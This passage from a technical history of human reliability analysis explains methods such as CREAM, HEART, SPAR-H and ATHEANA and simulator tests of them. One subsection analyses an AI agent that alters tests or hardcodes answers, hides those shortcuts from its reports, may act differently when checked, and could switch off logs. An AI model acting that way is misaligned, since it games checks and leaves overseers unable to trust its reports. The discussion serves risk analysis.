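
Better ratings cannot fix this. The largest nominal HEP for observation is 70 times the smallest, and each weight multiplies both by the same factor, so their ratio stays at 70 unless the larger one reaches the ceiling of 1. The scrambled interval spans only a factor of 10 and the opportunistic interval a factor of 50, so neither can contain both values at that ratio. Bedford and Bayley concluded that the intervals were too narrow and that the two versions were better regarded as distinct methods.

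Dougherty's complaint also applies to this method in part, because although it was designed to capture thinking, it is most sensitive to conditions when people are carrying out actions. Between the best and worst conditions, the combined weight for execution varies by a factor of 93,750, but the weight for interpretation varies by a factor of only 2,400. Bedford and Bayley, who found this, suggested looking for further conditions that affect interpretation.

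Their study compares versions of CREAM with each other, so it cannot show which one better matches how people behave. Hollnagel had offered the probabilities and weights as plausible rather than definitive. In the best-known early test, *Error mode prediction* (Hollnagel, Kaarstad and Lee, 1999) used CREAM to predict which kinds of error operators would make with different alarm systems, and over 70% of the predictions were correct. That is some evidence that the scheme identifies the right kinds of mistakes, but no evidence that a tactical crew fails between 1 time in 1,000 and 1 time in 10.

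Kim, Seong and Hollnagel (2006), in *A probabilistic approach for determining the control mode in CREAM*, later replaced the fixed chart with a Bayesian network, which uses probabilities to represent uncertainty about which mode a crew is in. The network does not address the failure rate within each mode.

To answer it, someone would have to observe many crews, classify their control mode and count their errors. A protocol by Palmqvist, Bergström and Henriqson uses observation and questionnaires to assign a team to one of the four modes in each interval of time. By design, it does not score behavior as good or bad, so it supplies the classification without the error counts. Keeping the two separate would be useful in a test, because if observers called a crew "scrambled" for making mistakes, scrambled crews would have a high error rate by definition.

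Even with such data, the intervals would be hard to refute. The strategic range spans a factor of 2,000, and neighboring ranges overlap, so an error rate of 0.005 fits both a strategic crew and a tactical one.

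## Multipliers for working conditions: HEART and SPAR-H (1985 to 2005)

CREAM's extended method ends by multiplying a nominal HEP by a weight for the conditions. Two other methods do little more than this multiplication. J. C. Williams introduced the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART) in Britain in 1985, and the Idaho National Laboratory developed the first version of SPAR-H for the NRC in 1994. With either one, the analyst picks a starting rate, decides which conditions are bad, and multiplies. The analyst does not have to split the task into small steps, as in THERP, or work out how much control the crew has.

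### HEART and the proportion of effect

HEART sorts tasks into nine generic types, each with its own nominal HEP. Restoring a system to its normal state by following a procedure, with some checking, has a nominal HEP of 0.003. Williams also listed 38 "error-producing conditions", HEART's name for PSFs. Each has a maximum effect, the largest factor by which it can multiply the nominal HEP. Unfamiliarity with the task can multiply it by up to 17, and the operator's ill health by up to 1.2.

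Conditions are rarely at their worst, so the analyst also judges what proportion of the maximum effect applies, from 0 to 1. Each condition then contributes a multiplier:

multiplier = (E − 1) × A + 1

Here E is the maximum effect and A is the assessed proportion. The multiplier rises from 1 when A is 0 to E when A is 1. The HEP is the nominal HEP times all the multipliers, capped at 1.

In a common teaching example, an inexperienced operator has to isolate a bypass line at a plant that may soon close. The nominal HEP is 0.003.

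| Condition | Maximum effect | Assessed proportion | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperience | 3 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| The task needs the opposite of the operator's usual technique | 6 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| The operator misjudges the risk | 4 | 0.8 | 3.4 |
| Conflicting objectives | 2.5 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Low morale | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.12 |

The product of the multipliers is about 90, so the HEP is 0.27. The analyst sets the proportions by judgment. Halving all five would reduce the HEP to 0.055, and setting them all to 1 would raise it to 0.65. Williams never fully released the data behind the maximum effects, so outsiders cannot check those effects either.

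### SPAR-H: two rates and eight factors

According to *The SPAR-H Human Reliability Analysis Method* (Gertman, Blackman and colleagues, 2005), the NRC's staff wanted the method for tasks such as judging how serious an inspection finding was or screening reports of plant events for signs that an accident had been close. THERP took too much training and time for such work, and SPAR-H simplified even Swain's shorter 1987 version of THERP.

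SPAR-H has only two nominal HEPs, 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action. Diagnosis covers all the mental work in a task, from interpreting an unfamiliar accident to simply deciding to act. In *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance*, Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2011) tell analysts to include both diagnosis and action in almost every HFE, calculate them separately and add the results.

The analyst then rates eight PSFs. A nominal rating has a multiplier of 1, and the others are as follows.

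| Factor | Worse than nominal | Better than nominal |
|---|---|---|
| Available time | Barely adequate 10; inadequate, certain failure | Extra 0.1; expansive 0.01 |
| Stress | High 2; extreme 5 | None |
| Complexity | Moderate 2; high 5 | Obvious diagnosis 0.1 (diagnosis only) |
| Experience and training | Low 10 for diagnosis, 3 for action | High 0.5 |
| Procedures | Poor 5; incomplete 20; not available 50 | Diagnostic or symptom-based 0.5 (diagnosis only) |
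| Displays and controls | Poor 10; missing or misleading 50 | Good 0.5 |
| Fitness for duty | Degraded 5; unfit, certain failure | None |
| Work processes | Poor 2 for diagnosis, 5 for action | Good 0.8 for diagnosis, 0.5 for action |

Whaley and colleagues advise leaving a factor at nominal unless the analyst has enough information to judge it and thinks it drives performance in that situation. For example, a missing procedure counts only if the crew needed one.

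A SPAR-H analysis is quick, but a single rating can change its result by a factor of five. In Bell and Swain's THERP example, the crew has to switch its pumps to the sump while ten alarms are sounding. If a SPAR-H analyst rates the stress as high and everything else as nominal, the error probability is 0.02 for diagnosis and 0.002 for action, or 0.022 in total. That is close to the 0.0196 that Bell and Swain calculated from four separate errors and a recovery. If the analyst also rates complexity as high because of the alarms, the total becomes 0.11.

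### Keeping the answer below 1

Suppose a crew has to diagnose a fault under high stress (2), with high complexity (5) and poor procedures (5). The multipliers come to 50 and the HEP to 0.5. If the displays are also poor (10), the HEP comes to 5, which is impossible for a probability. The 2005 worksheets therefore use a different formula when three or more factors are worse than nominal:

HEP = N × M / (N × (M − 1) + 1)

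N is the nominal HEP and M is the product of the multipliers.

| Conditions | M | N × M | Corrected HEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| High stress, high complexity, poor procedures | 50 | 0.5 | 0.34 |
| The same, with poor displays | 500 | 5 | 0.83 |

The corrected formula multiplies the odds of failure instead of the probability. A nominal HEP of 0.01 means odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying by 50 gives odds of 50 to 99, or 50 failures in 149 attempts, a probability of 0.34. Odds can grow without limit while the probability stays below 1. The two calculations nearly agree when the resulting HEP is small. High stress alone, for example, gives 0.0198 with the correction and 0.02 without it.

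Because the correction applies only when there are three or more bad factors, adding a third can lower the estimated chance of error. A crew with no procedure (50) and high stress (2) has two bad factors, so its diagnosis HEP is 0.01 × 100 = 1, or certain failure. If the task is also moderately complex (2), the correction applies and the HEP falls to 0.67. Using the corrected formula every time would prevent this. Whaley and colleagues instead reserve the correction for cases where the result might exceed 1. An analyst who follows their wording could report 0.5 for the first row of the table, where the 2005 rule gives 0.34.

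Favorable multipliers can instead make the HEP implausibly low. Expansive time, an obvious diagnosis and a highly trained crew would reduce the diagnosis HEP to 0.000005. Whaley and colleagues suggest a floor of 0.00001 for any single HEP. They argue that a man in his forties has about a one-in-a-million chance per hour of dying of a heart attack, so at HEPs that low, events left out of the model start to matter as much as the errors in it. They also point out that the crew at Three Mile Island erred despite having hours to spare.

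### Where the multipliers come from

The 2005 report did not explain where its multipliers came from. *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007) traced most of them to THERP.

SPAR-H's nominal HEP for action matches several entries in THERP's tables, such as the one for picking the wrong control from a clearly arranged group. Its nominal HEP for diagnosis is the 30-minute value on THERP's diagnosis curve, which gives the probability that a crew has not yet diagnosed an event. The multipliers for available time come from other points on the same curve, which gives 0.1 at 20 minutes (10 times nominal) and 0.001 at one hour (a tenth of nominal). Because the curve rests on expert consensus, so do SPAR-H's main figures for diagnosis. The figures also changed meaning in SPAR-H, because THERP's curve measures time in minutes since the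 alarm, whereas a SPAR-H analyst mainly compares the time available with the time the task requires.

For complexity, the developers used THERP's figures for a crew facing several alarms at once. They treated three alarms as nominal complexity, four as moderate, and six as high. The multiplier of 50 for misleading displays comes from an entry about controls that work the opposite way from what people expect.

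Where THERP had no suitable entry, the developers used other methods or their own judgment. The multiplier for poor work processes is based on HEART, and the one for good work processes is based on CREAM. THERP covers little about conditions that help people, so most of the multipliers below 1 came from expert judgment.

Several values changed between the first published version and the 2005 one.

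| Condition | 1995 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 10 | 50 |
| Poor displays and controls (older plant) | 5 | 10 |
| Little training, for an action | 10 | 3 |
| Poor teamwork (later, poor work processes) | 10 | 2 for diagnosis, 5 for action |
| Far more time than needed | 1 | 0.01 |

Boring and Blackman attribute some of these changes to experts who thought the old values were too pessimistic or understated an effect. Others came from matching the factor to a different THERP entry. Boring and Blackman do not claim that the results are valid estimates, and they advise analysts to check any HEP against plant history and other analyses.

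### What multiplying assumes

Multiplying the factors together is correct only if each condition has the same proportional effect whatever the other conditions are. Boring and Blackman acknowledge that this may be false, and THERP gives a reason to doubt it, because there the effect of experience depends on stress. At very low stress, THERP's adjustment is the same for novices and experienced staff, but at high stress it can reach 10 for novices and only 5 for experienced staff. In SPAR-H, by contrast, low training multiplies the HEP for an action by 3 at any level of stress.

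The factors also overlap. Stress often results from a lack of time, a complex situation or poor procedures, each of which has its own multiplier. In the sump example, the ten alarms may cause both the stress and the complexity. If so, the estimate of 0.11 counts them twice. Whaley and colleagues tell the analyst to find the main driver and adjust only for that. If the crew's main difficulty is that it has five minutes to act, the analyst should adjust only for time. This advice is sensible, but two analysts can disagree about the main driver and get different numbers from the same facts.

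Laumann and Rasmussen (2014), in *Suggestions for improvements to the definitions of SPAR-H performance shaping factors*, examined the definitions of six of SPAR-H's eight factors. They reviewed the research on each factor, read analyses from the petroleum industry and interviewed the consultants who had used SPAR-H there. They cite a study by Boring in which analysts' ratings of available time and stress correlated at 0.67 for diagnosis and 0.50 for action. They attribute this to overlapping definitions, since SPAR-H's documents are inconsistent about whether time pressure belongs under time or stress. The correlation alone cannot confirm that explanation, because events that leave little time may also be more frightening, in which case both ratings could be right.

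Their examples of inconsistency are harder to dismiss. If a plant has no procedure for an action, the multiplier is 50. If it has one but the crew does not use it, that counts as poor work processes and the multiplier is 5, even though the crew is working without instructions in both cases. Having to switch between several procedures counts as complexity, although the fault lies in the procedures. The definition of work processes covers everything from safety culture to disputes between departments, and Laumann and Rasmussen found it too vague to tell what research to look up. They proposed replacing work processes with two factors, one for teamwork and one for attitudes to safety.

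They also argued that many of the multipliers were wrong. They thought 0.01 for expansive time was very optimistic, and that the multiplier for a crew with no training on the scenario should be 50 instead of 10. For night work they suggested 1.3, which fits a meta-analysis that found 28% more accidents and injuries on night shifts than on morning shifts. This is one of the few multipliers in this literature that is closely supported by counts of real events, although those events were industrial injuries rather than control room errors. For most of the others, they wanted experts to set new values after reviewing the research.

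SPAR-H also gives a condition the same effect in almost every task. For moderately high stress, it drops THERP's separate multiplier of 5 for dynamic tasks and applies THERP's other multiplier, 2, to everything, including diagnosis. Most of the other multipliers also come from one kind of task, because a THERP entry usually matched either diagnosis or action and the developers used it for both. For example, a multiplier based on the chance of missing one alarm among six also applies to diagnosing a problem in a reactor. HEART gives its nine task types different starting error probabilities, but each condition has the same maximum effect in all of them.

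One alternative is to study conditions in combination. Groth's *A Data-Informed Model of Performance Shaping Factors* uses correlation and factor analysis to look for "error contexts", groups of PSFs that together raise the probability of error by more than their separate effects would suggest. It proposes replacing the multiplication with a Bayesian model that analysts could update with new data. Such a model needs many records of errors and the conditions they occurred in, which are much scarcer than expert opinions about single factors.

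### Versions for other industries

A list of conditions is easier to adapt to a new industry than THERP's tables of switches and meters. Jafarli and Al-Douri mention several adaptations in *Identifying Human Failure Events (HFEs) in the Context of Aviation Incidents*. The European air traffic agency introduced CARA, a version of HEART for air traffic controllers, in 2007. Burns and colleagues adapted SPAR-H to pilots, with estimates for skill-based, rule-based and knowledge-based actions. HEART was never specific to nuclear power, and a nuclear version, NARA, was also developed in 2004.

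Laumann and Rasmussen's work was part of Petro-HRA, a Norwegian project to adapt SPAR-H to major accidents in the oil and gas industry. To suit that setting, they wanted to replace general stress with "threat stress", the fear of being hurt, and to treat a fire in the control room as certain failure. They also wanted to drop the credit for good procedures, because they thought a high-risk industry should have them anyway.

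Even within nuclear power, SPAR-H needed changes for accidents in which the reactor core has already been damaged. In *Modification of the SPAR-H Method to Support HRA for Level 2 PSA*, St. Germain, Boring and colleagues removed the ratings that make no sense at that point, such as an obvious diagnosis, a highly experienced crew or good displays. Analysts must rate stress as at least high, and the paper recommends at least moderate complexity once the emergency organization has taken over from the control room. With high stress and moderate complexity, the estimated probability of a diagnosis error starts at 0.04. Under the ordinary rules, an optimistic analyst could have combined the three removed ratings and reached 0.00025, 160 times lower. St. Germain and colleagues only restricted which ratings an analyst may choose and did not change the multipliers.

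## Wrong actions, rule-breaking and deliberate acts (1990 to 2026)

An analyst can use THERP, CREAM, HEART or SPAR-H to estimate the probability of a failure only after identifying it. The analyst can derive possible omissions from the list of required actions, but possible commissions are far more numerous. For illustration, a crew with 300 switches could make 300 single wrong moves at any moment and 44,850 pairs of wrong moves. Most would be harmless, but no document lists the harmful ones.

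Barriere, Wreathall and colleagues (1995), in *Multidisciplinary Framework for Human Reliability Analysis*, argued that American plant models included few errors of commission largely because the methods gave analysts no way to find them. They proposed modeling a wrong action only if it degrades a safety function, a safety system or other equipment that affects risk. This greatly shortens the list of actions to model, but it does not explain why a trained crew would take one of them, and without a reason an analyst can hardly judge how likely the action is.

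The crew at Three Mile Island cut back the injection of cooling water because they believed the system was full. The stuck valve was at the top of the pressurizer, a tank that keeps the reactor's cooling water under pressure. Operators used the water level in this tank to judge how much water the whole system held. With the valve open, water rose into the tank, so the gauge went up while the reactor was losing water. According to the NRC's *ATHEANA User's Guide* (2007), the crew persisted even as signs of trouble accumulated. The injection pumps had started automatically, so the crew had not omitted a step.

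This kind of error continued despite better procedures and training. A 1995 study by NRC staff, done long after the reforms that followed the accident, found 14 events in 41 months in which operators wrongly bypassed or disabled an automatic safety feature. The NRC cited the study in 2000.

### ATHEANA: searching for situations that mislead

The NRC had started work in 1992 on a new method, ATHEANA (A Technique for Human Event Analysis), which appeared in a first version in 1996 and in full in 2000. Its developers had reviewed serious accidents and concluded that trained people with good procedures rarely make dangerous errors at random, but make them when unfamiliar plant behavior looks familiar. Operators recognize most events by their pattern, which is fast and usually right but misleads them when an event differs slightly from the one they have in mind. Instructors had noticed that they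 could make crews fail in a simulator by choosing the right combination of plant conditions and expectations.

Analysts using ATHEANA therefore estimate how likely the plant is to get into a state in which an error becomes very likely, whereas earlier analysts estimated how likely a crew was to err in the expected version of an accident.

The method separates an HFE from the unsafe actions that can cause it. Suppose a reactor loses both its main and its backup supply of feedwater. The crew must then cool it by "feed and bleed", which means pumping water in and letting it out through relief valves. The HFE is the failure of this cooling. The crew could cause it by never starting feed and bleed, or by stopping it too early, which is an error of commission. How an operator stops a pump can also matter. If the operator turns its switch to "off", a new automatic signal may restart the pump, but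 if the operator pulls the switch into its locked position, someone has to release it first.

An error-forcing context is a combination of plant conditions and PSFs that makes an unsafe action more likely. Plant conditions include a faulty gauge, valves in unusual positions and an alarm with a history of false warnings. PSFs include training and procedures. A faulty gauge may do little harm if the crew habitually checks a second one, and a gap in training may never matter while all the gauges work.

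The analyst first describes the base case, the accident as operators expect it to unfold, and then looks for plausible deviations in four ways:

1. Change the physical course of the accident, for example by making a leak larger or having a pump weaken before it fails, and ask how operators would read the result.
2. Follow the written procedures through the changed accident to see where they mislead.
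3. Look for shared support systems, such as a common power supply, and for earlier human actions that affect several pieces of equipment.
4. Work backward from a catalog of error types and operators' habits to the plant conditions that would trigger them.

For feed and bleed, the NRC gives examples of what such a search might find. The backup feedwater might run weakly for a while, so the crew passes the relevant step in the procedure before the supply fails completely. The repair might seem minutes away, so the crew waits too long. A key gauge might be out of service for calibration. Habits also matter, and Dawson (2007), in *Evaluation of Human Error Probabilities for Post-Initiating Events*, mentions an informal rule to "beat the automatic system when practical", which makes an error of commission more likely than a rule to wait for the automatic system would.

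### Putting numbers on a context

ATHEANA multiplies the probability of each context by the probability of the unsafe action in that context, and adds up the results:

P(HFE) = Σ P(context) × P(unsafe action given context)

The sum covers every unsafe action that leads to the human failure event (HFE), in both the expected context and the error-forcing ones. In the NRC's example, nine out of ten accidents go as expected, and in the tenth, a series of extra equipment failures and alarms distracts the crew.

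| Context | Probability of context | Never starts feed and bleed | Stops too early | Contribution to HEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As expected | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0091 |
| Extra failures and alarms | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0110 |
| Total | | | | 0.0201 |

The difficult 10% of cases account for more than half of the HEP. An analyst who considered only the expected case would have reported an HEP of about 0.01.

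The effect is larger in a second example, where the HEP is 0.005 in the expected case. Extra alarms occur in half of all events, and an unusually slow and methodical crew is on duty a quarter of the time. If these are independent, they coincide in 12.5% of events, which raises the HEP to 0.3 in those events. The average is 0.875 × 0.005 + 0.125 × 0.3 = 0.042, about eight times the expected-case figure. Both examples depend on a dangerous context that is also fairly common. If the slow crew and the alarms coincided once in 1,000 events, they would add only 0.0003. The NRC also advises against searching for such contexts when the ordinary HEP is already above about 0.3, since it has little room to rise.

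Analysts can often estimate the probability of a context from equipment records, but the probability of the unsafe action is harder to estimate. The 2000 report drew on HEART's task types and conditions, but the NRC later turned to a panel of experts, including operators and instructors. Jain (2004), in *Status Report for the ACRS Joint Subcommittees*, explains that a facilitator asks the panel what they know or have seen that bears on the chance of failure, not just their opinion of the probability, and then leads them to a consensus. Unlike SPAR-H, this approach allows a condition to have a different effect in each situation. However, no table of standard values constrains the panel, so a different panel might choose different numbers. In 2000 the NRC acknowledged that ATHEANA's results needed to be more repeatable.

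Cooper, Ramey-Smith and colleagues (1996), in *A Technique for Human Error Analysis (ATHEANA)*, had tried an early version of the method on the Surry plant in Virginia, whose published risk model included only errors of omission. They chose an error much like the one at Three Mile Island. A relief valve sticks open, the pressurizer gauge gives a wrong reading, and the crew stops the injection pumps, believing that the procedure allows it. Cooper and colleagues estimated a probability of 0.00075 for the error and a core damage frequency of 0.000015 a year, or once in about 67,000 years. The trial showed that an analyst could find a plausible error of commission and fit it into an existing risk model, but it could not show that the estimated probability was right.

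The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (1999), an expert body that advises the NRC, criticized the inconsistent definition of error-forcing context, ATHEANA's central term, in its letter on the main ATHEANA report, *NUREG-1624, Revision 1*. Parry, Wreathall and colleagues, in *A Process for Application of ATHEANA*, describe a context that "virtually forces operators to fail", while the NRC's 2007 glossary requires only that unsafe actions be more likely. If the context forced the error, P(unsafe action given context) would be close to 1, and the analyst would need only the probability of the context, which equipment records can often supply. The highest conditional probabilities in the NRC's two illustrations are 0.1 and 0.3, so the result still depends heavily on expert judgment.

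By 2007, few analysts had used ATHEANA, and the NRC conceded that experience had not yet shown a need to include errors of commission in every analysis. The method's best-known application was a study of pressurized thermal shock, in which sudden cooling could crack a reactor vessel. The study helped the NRC conclude that it could relax its rule on the subject, so deliberately searching for misleading situations does not always make a plant look more dangerous.

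Other researchers narrowed the search for errors of commission in different ways. Julius, Jorgenson and colleagues looked for points where a misread gauge would send a crew down the wrong branch of a procedure. CESA (Commission Errors Search and Assessment), developed at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland, starts with actions that operators already know from their procedures and looks for accidents in which those actions would do harm. For example, stopping the injection pumps is correct when the reactor is full, so the analyst looks for leaks that make it seem full. CESA relies on the list of required actions that analysts already have, so it is less useful for actions that a crew improvises.

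### When people break the rules

In *Human Error* (1990), the psychologist James Reason sorted unsafe acts by what the person intended. His categories have shaped much of the later work on HRA.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | The plan is right, but the person does something else | Means to start pump B and turns the switch for pump A |
| Lapse | The plan is right, but the person forgets part of it | Forgets to reopen a valve after a test |
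| Mistake | The person does what was planned, but the plan is wrong | Stops the injection because the reactor seems full |
| Violation | The person knowingly departs from a rule | Skips a required second check to finish on time |

Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations can each produce an omission or a commission. Most violations are not meant to cause harm. Someone who skips a valve check, for example, expects the valve to be in the right position and is usually correct.

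ATHEANA includes violations, which it calls circumventions. Dawson reports that it groups them with mistakes as failures of thinking, separate from slips and lapses. The grouping makes sense for recovery because someone who has turned the wrong switch may notice at once, whereas someone who thinks the action is justified has no reason to recheck it. ATHEANA also assumes that operators are rational, so even a deliberate departure from the rules has an explanation an analyst can look for. In 2000 the NRC listed several maintenance practices that encourage such departures. If instruments are often out of calibration, operators learn to distrust them, and if staff routinely bypass an interlock (a device that blocks unsafe actions), they may also bypass it when it is needed.

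Violations play a smaller part in other methods. In SPAR-H, ignoring an available procedure counts as poor work processes and multiplies the HEP for an action by 5. INTENT, a method the Idaho laboratory produced in 1990, covers twenty errors of intention, including some that arise from people's attitudes or their view of the consequences. Experts gave each error a low probability for good conditions and a high one for bad conditions, and the analyst chooses a value in between.

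A routine violation can have a fairly stable rate. If a night shift is always short-staffed and skips the second check on half its rounds, an observer could count the skipped checks and expect a similar share next month. But the plant's records would be a poor source, because people who skip a check often sign for it anyway.

### Where human reliability analysis stops

THERP covers only people who mean well. In its 1980 draft of the THERP handbook, the NRC distinguished error from malevolent behavior, which it described as "calculated to produce a harmful effect". ATHEANA has a similar limit. In 2000 the NRC wrote that the people in the accidents it reviewed had not knowingly erred, because their actions had seemed correct to them at the time.

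The exclusion has a mathematical reason as well. An HEP describes failures that occur without regard to how much damage they will do. In the backup-pump example, a supervisor who catches nine out of ten failures reduces the HEP from 0.02 to 0.002. Suppose the supervisor is also out of the room 1% of the time and catches nothing then. For an honest crew, the HEP barely changes:

0.02 × (0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 1) = 0.0022

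An operator who wants the pump to stay off can wait until the supervisor leaves. The supervisor is still rarely absent, but that no longer protects the plant, and neither 0.02 nor 0.1 describes what will happen.

A good record is also weaker evidence when the concern is sabotage. If someone has performed a task 3,000 times without failure, and future occasions resemble the past ones, a statistician can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. But a saboteur waiting for a particular occasion would have the same record. Backup equipment also has less predictable benefits, because a second pump protects against random failures of the first, but a saboteur can disable both.

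One could still estimate how many employees in a large industry attempt sabotage each year. That estimate would be of little use for predicting what one operator will do at one switch, and it would change as security changed. Physical protection therefore starts from what sabotage could cause. In 1999 the International Atomic Energy Agency recommended that safety and security specialists evaluate the possible consequences of malevolent acts, given the threat each state had decided to plan for. A fault tree is still useful for this work because it shows which combinations of equipment a saboteur would have to disable and does not require a probability that anyone will try.

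### Shortcuts and concealment in learned components

A learned component can go wrong on either side of this boundary. Suppose an AI agent must repair a program until it passes a set of automatic tests. If the agent misdiagnoses the fault and writes a repair that does not work, it has made a mistake, and an analyst can count such failures under stated conditions.

The agent might instead alter the tests, or make the program return the expected answers without doing the calculation. This can happen when training rewarded passing tests, which was only a stand-in for what the developers wanted. The result resembles a violation, because the agent departs from the purpose of its instructions in a way that achieves something. The cause is a flawed training target, though, and the analyst does not need to decide whether the agent understood the rule. ATHEANA's formula suits this case. If 5% of repair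 tasks offer a shortcut, and the agent takes it in a fifth of those, it takes one in 0.05 × 0.2 = 1% of all tasks. (These numbers are also illustrative.)

In the third case, the agent takes the shortcut and omits it from its account of the work. Concealment here describes the agent's output and does not imply a motive. It still undermines the count, as a false signature does in a plant's records.

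Suppose an agent takes 200 shortcuts in 1,000 tasks and admits 150 of them. Its developers then train it further, penalizing each shortcut it admits. The agent could respond by taking fewer shortcuts or by admitting fewer. If it still takes 200 but admits only 50, a monitor that counts admitted shortcuts will show a two-thirds drop, while the number the agent doesn't admit will have risen from 50 to 150.

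One view is that an AI agent's shortcuts and concealment can have a rate like any other failure. An analyst can run the same model thousands of times in the same situation, which nobody can do with a control room crew. The analyst can also compare the finished program and its tests with the originals to count shortcuts that the agent did not mention. On this view, shortcuts and concealment are unsafe actions that become likely in certain contexts, and the analyst should find those contexts and measure how often the actions occur in each.

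The opposing view is that the measured rate may not carry over to ordinary use, because a model may behave differently when there are signs that someone is checking. An agent with enough access could also change its own context, for example by switching off a log, so the analyst could not treat P(context) as fixed. Further training to reduce the behavior may only make it less visible.

The case for estimating a rate of misbehavior is strong when the analyst fixes the model version, samples the kinds of tasks the model will meet, and checks the work itself instead of the model's account of it. Analysts can often meet those conditions for ordinary shortcuts. If the behavior depends on whether anyone is checking, even a long series of clean tests is weak evidence about unchecked work, just as a clean record is weak evidence that someone is not a saboteur. The analyst then has to assume, as security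 specialists do, that the harmful act will occur, and work out how much damage the agent's access would allow. Pan and colleagues recommend giving agents only the permissions of an untrusted software account, which limits that damage without requiring an estimate of how often an agent will misbehave.

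## Tests of the methods (1989 to 2016)

By the late 1980s, risk analysts had several ways to estimate an HEP and little evidence that any of them worked. Researchers can check a method by having several teams apply it to the same problem and seeing whether their estimates agree, or by comparing the estimates with how often people actually fail. Researchers started with the first check, which is easier because it doesn't require counting errors.

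### Two early tests

The European Commission's research center at Ispra, Italy, organized a benchmark exercise, and André Poucet reported the results in 1989. Fifteen teams from 11 countries analyzed errors in a routine test of a safety system and the operators' response to a disturbance, all at the same plant. They used THERP, HCR and several other methods. Their estimates for the same failure differed by orders of magnitude, even between teams that used the same method. Poucet attributed much of the disagreement to how each team chose to represent the task in its method's terms before calculating anything. Bell and Swain had made a similar choice when they counted four valves as one task.

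Nobody knew the true probabilities at Ispra, so the exercise could not show which team was closest. In 1996 and 1997, Barry Kirwan, a British researcher, and his colleagues published a test that used 30 tasks with known error rates. They asked 30 working analysts to estimate those rates. Ten used THERP, ten used HEART and ten used JHEDI, a quick method that Kirwan had developed for a British nuclear fuel reprocessing plant. Overall, 38% of the estimates were within a factor of 3 of the true value, and 72% were within a factor of 10. The three methods did about equally well. For 23 of the 30 analysts, the estimates correlated significantly with the true rates, so most analysts could tell error-prone tasks from safer ones.

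In the backup-pump example, an error of a factor of 10 in either direction would put the crew's HEP at 0.002 or 0.2 instead of 0.02, and the estimated frequency of losing cooling at once in 1,400 years or once in 50 years instead of once in 400. More than a quarter of the estimates in Kirwan's test were off by more than a factor of 10.

### Fourteen crews in a simulator

According to the NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014), earlier comparisons with real data had used tasks from outside nuclear control rooms, so they gave little idea of how the methods would do when a crew has to work out what has gone wrong in an emergency. The international study ran from 2007 to 2011 with organizations from ten countries and used the research simulator at Halden in Norway. Fourteen crews of licensed operators, all from the same plant, each faced two kinds of accident, with a simple and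 a complicated version of each.

Thirteen teams of analysts predicted how the crews would perform. One team submitted two analyses, and two teams used SPAR-H, so the 14 analyses covered 13 methods or combinations of methods, including THERP, HEART, CREAM, ATHEANA and CESA. For each HFE, a team had to supply an HEP, the PSFs it thought would matter most, and a description of how a crew might get into trouble.

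The study was blind. The crews did not know which accidents to expect. Halden's staff analyzed the recordings without seeing the predictions, and the group that assessed the predictions summarized them before learning how the crews had done. The analysts worked from a package of procedures, accident descriptions and notes on training. They could send in written questions but could not visit the plant or watch the crews.

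The first accident was a steam generator tube rupture. A steam generator passes hot water from the reactor through thin tubes to boil a separate supply of water, and when a tube breaks, radioactive water leaks into that supply. The crew has to find out which generator is leaking and isolate it. In the simple version, radiation readings pointed to the leak. In the complicated version, a steam line also broke and the crew had no radiation readings, so the main clue was a rising water level in one generator.

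In the plain version, all 14 crews isolated the right generator, but one took longer than the study allowed. The NRC counts all 14 as successes in its summary and the late crew as a failure in its detailed results. Four other crews had less than two minutes to spare. In the complicated version, 7 of the 14 crews missed the time limit, although all of them eventually isolated the generator.

The second accident was a total loss of feedwater, which a crew can manage by feed and bleed. The researchers defined six HFEs for it, but two only combined an early failure with a late one, leaving four separate events. One of the four never arose because it required a crew to have already failed in the simpler version of the accident, and none did. The study therefore has results for three feedwater events and nine tube-rupture events. Simulator problems reduced the number of crews in the feedwater runs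 to ten.

| Required action | Conditions | Crews that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Shut off a leaking relief valve within 5 minutes | Panel shows the valve as closed | 7 of 7 |
| Start feed and bleed before the steam generators run dry | Two of three level gauges wrong | 7 of 10 |
| Isolate the ruptured steam generator | Broken steam line, no radiation readings | 7 of 14 |
| Lower the reactor's pressure quickly | Complicated version | 2 of 14 |
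| Lower the reactor's pressure quickly | Plain version | 1 of 14 |
| Isolate the ruptured steam generator | Plain version | 1 of 14 |
| Cool the reactor quickly | Plain version | 1 of 14 |
| Cool the reactor quickly | Complicated version | 0 of 14 |
| Stop the emergency injection of water | Plain version | 0 of 14 |
| Start feed and bleed before the steam generators run dry | Plain version | 0 of 10 |
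| Start feed and bleed up to 25 minutes after they run dry | Two gauges wrong, first limit missed | 0 of 7 |
| Shut off a leaking relief valve within 5 minutes | Panel shows the valve as open | 0 of 7 |

The two relief-valve events differ only in what the panel showed. In both, a valve that the crew had used to lower the pressure stayed slightly open, as the valve at Three Mile Island had stuck open. Half the crews saw an indicator that wrongly showed the valve closed, and all of them failed, while none of the crews who saw that it was open failed. The five-minute limit explains part of this, because clear signs of a leak appeared only after it had passed. The next steps in the procedure also gave crews no reason to look at the valve again.

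Failure counts alone can be misleading. In the complicated feedwater accident, the procedure required crews to start feed and bleed when the levels in two generators fell below 12%. Two of the three gauges were faulty and would never show a level that low. Three crews started in time, but two of them did so only because they had driven the reactor's pressure up to a second limit that also required feed and bleed. The third noticed the faulty gauges, but it also had extra time because it was slow to lower the pressure in the generators. An expert rated that crew 1 out of 5. The researchers therefore considered near misses and visible trouble as well as failures when they ranked the events by difficulty.

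### What the analysts predicted

The teams had the same detailed descriptions but still disagreed widely. After setting aside the highest and lowest estimates for each event, the NRC found the rest spread over as much as a factor of 100 for the tube rupture and a factor of 10 or slightly more for the loss of feedwater. The loss of feedwater may have been easier to predict partly because the teams had by then seen some of the tube-rupture results and discussed them with Halden's staff.

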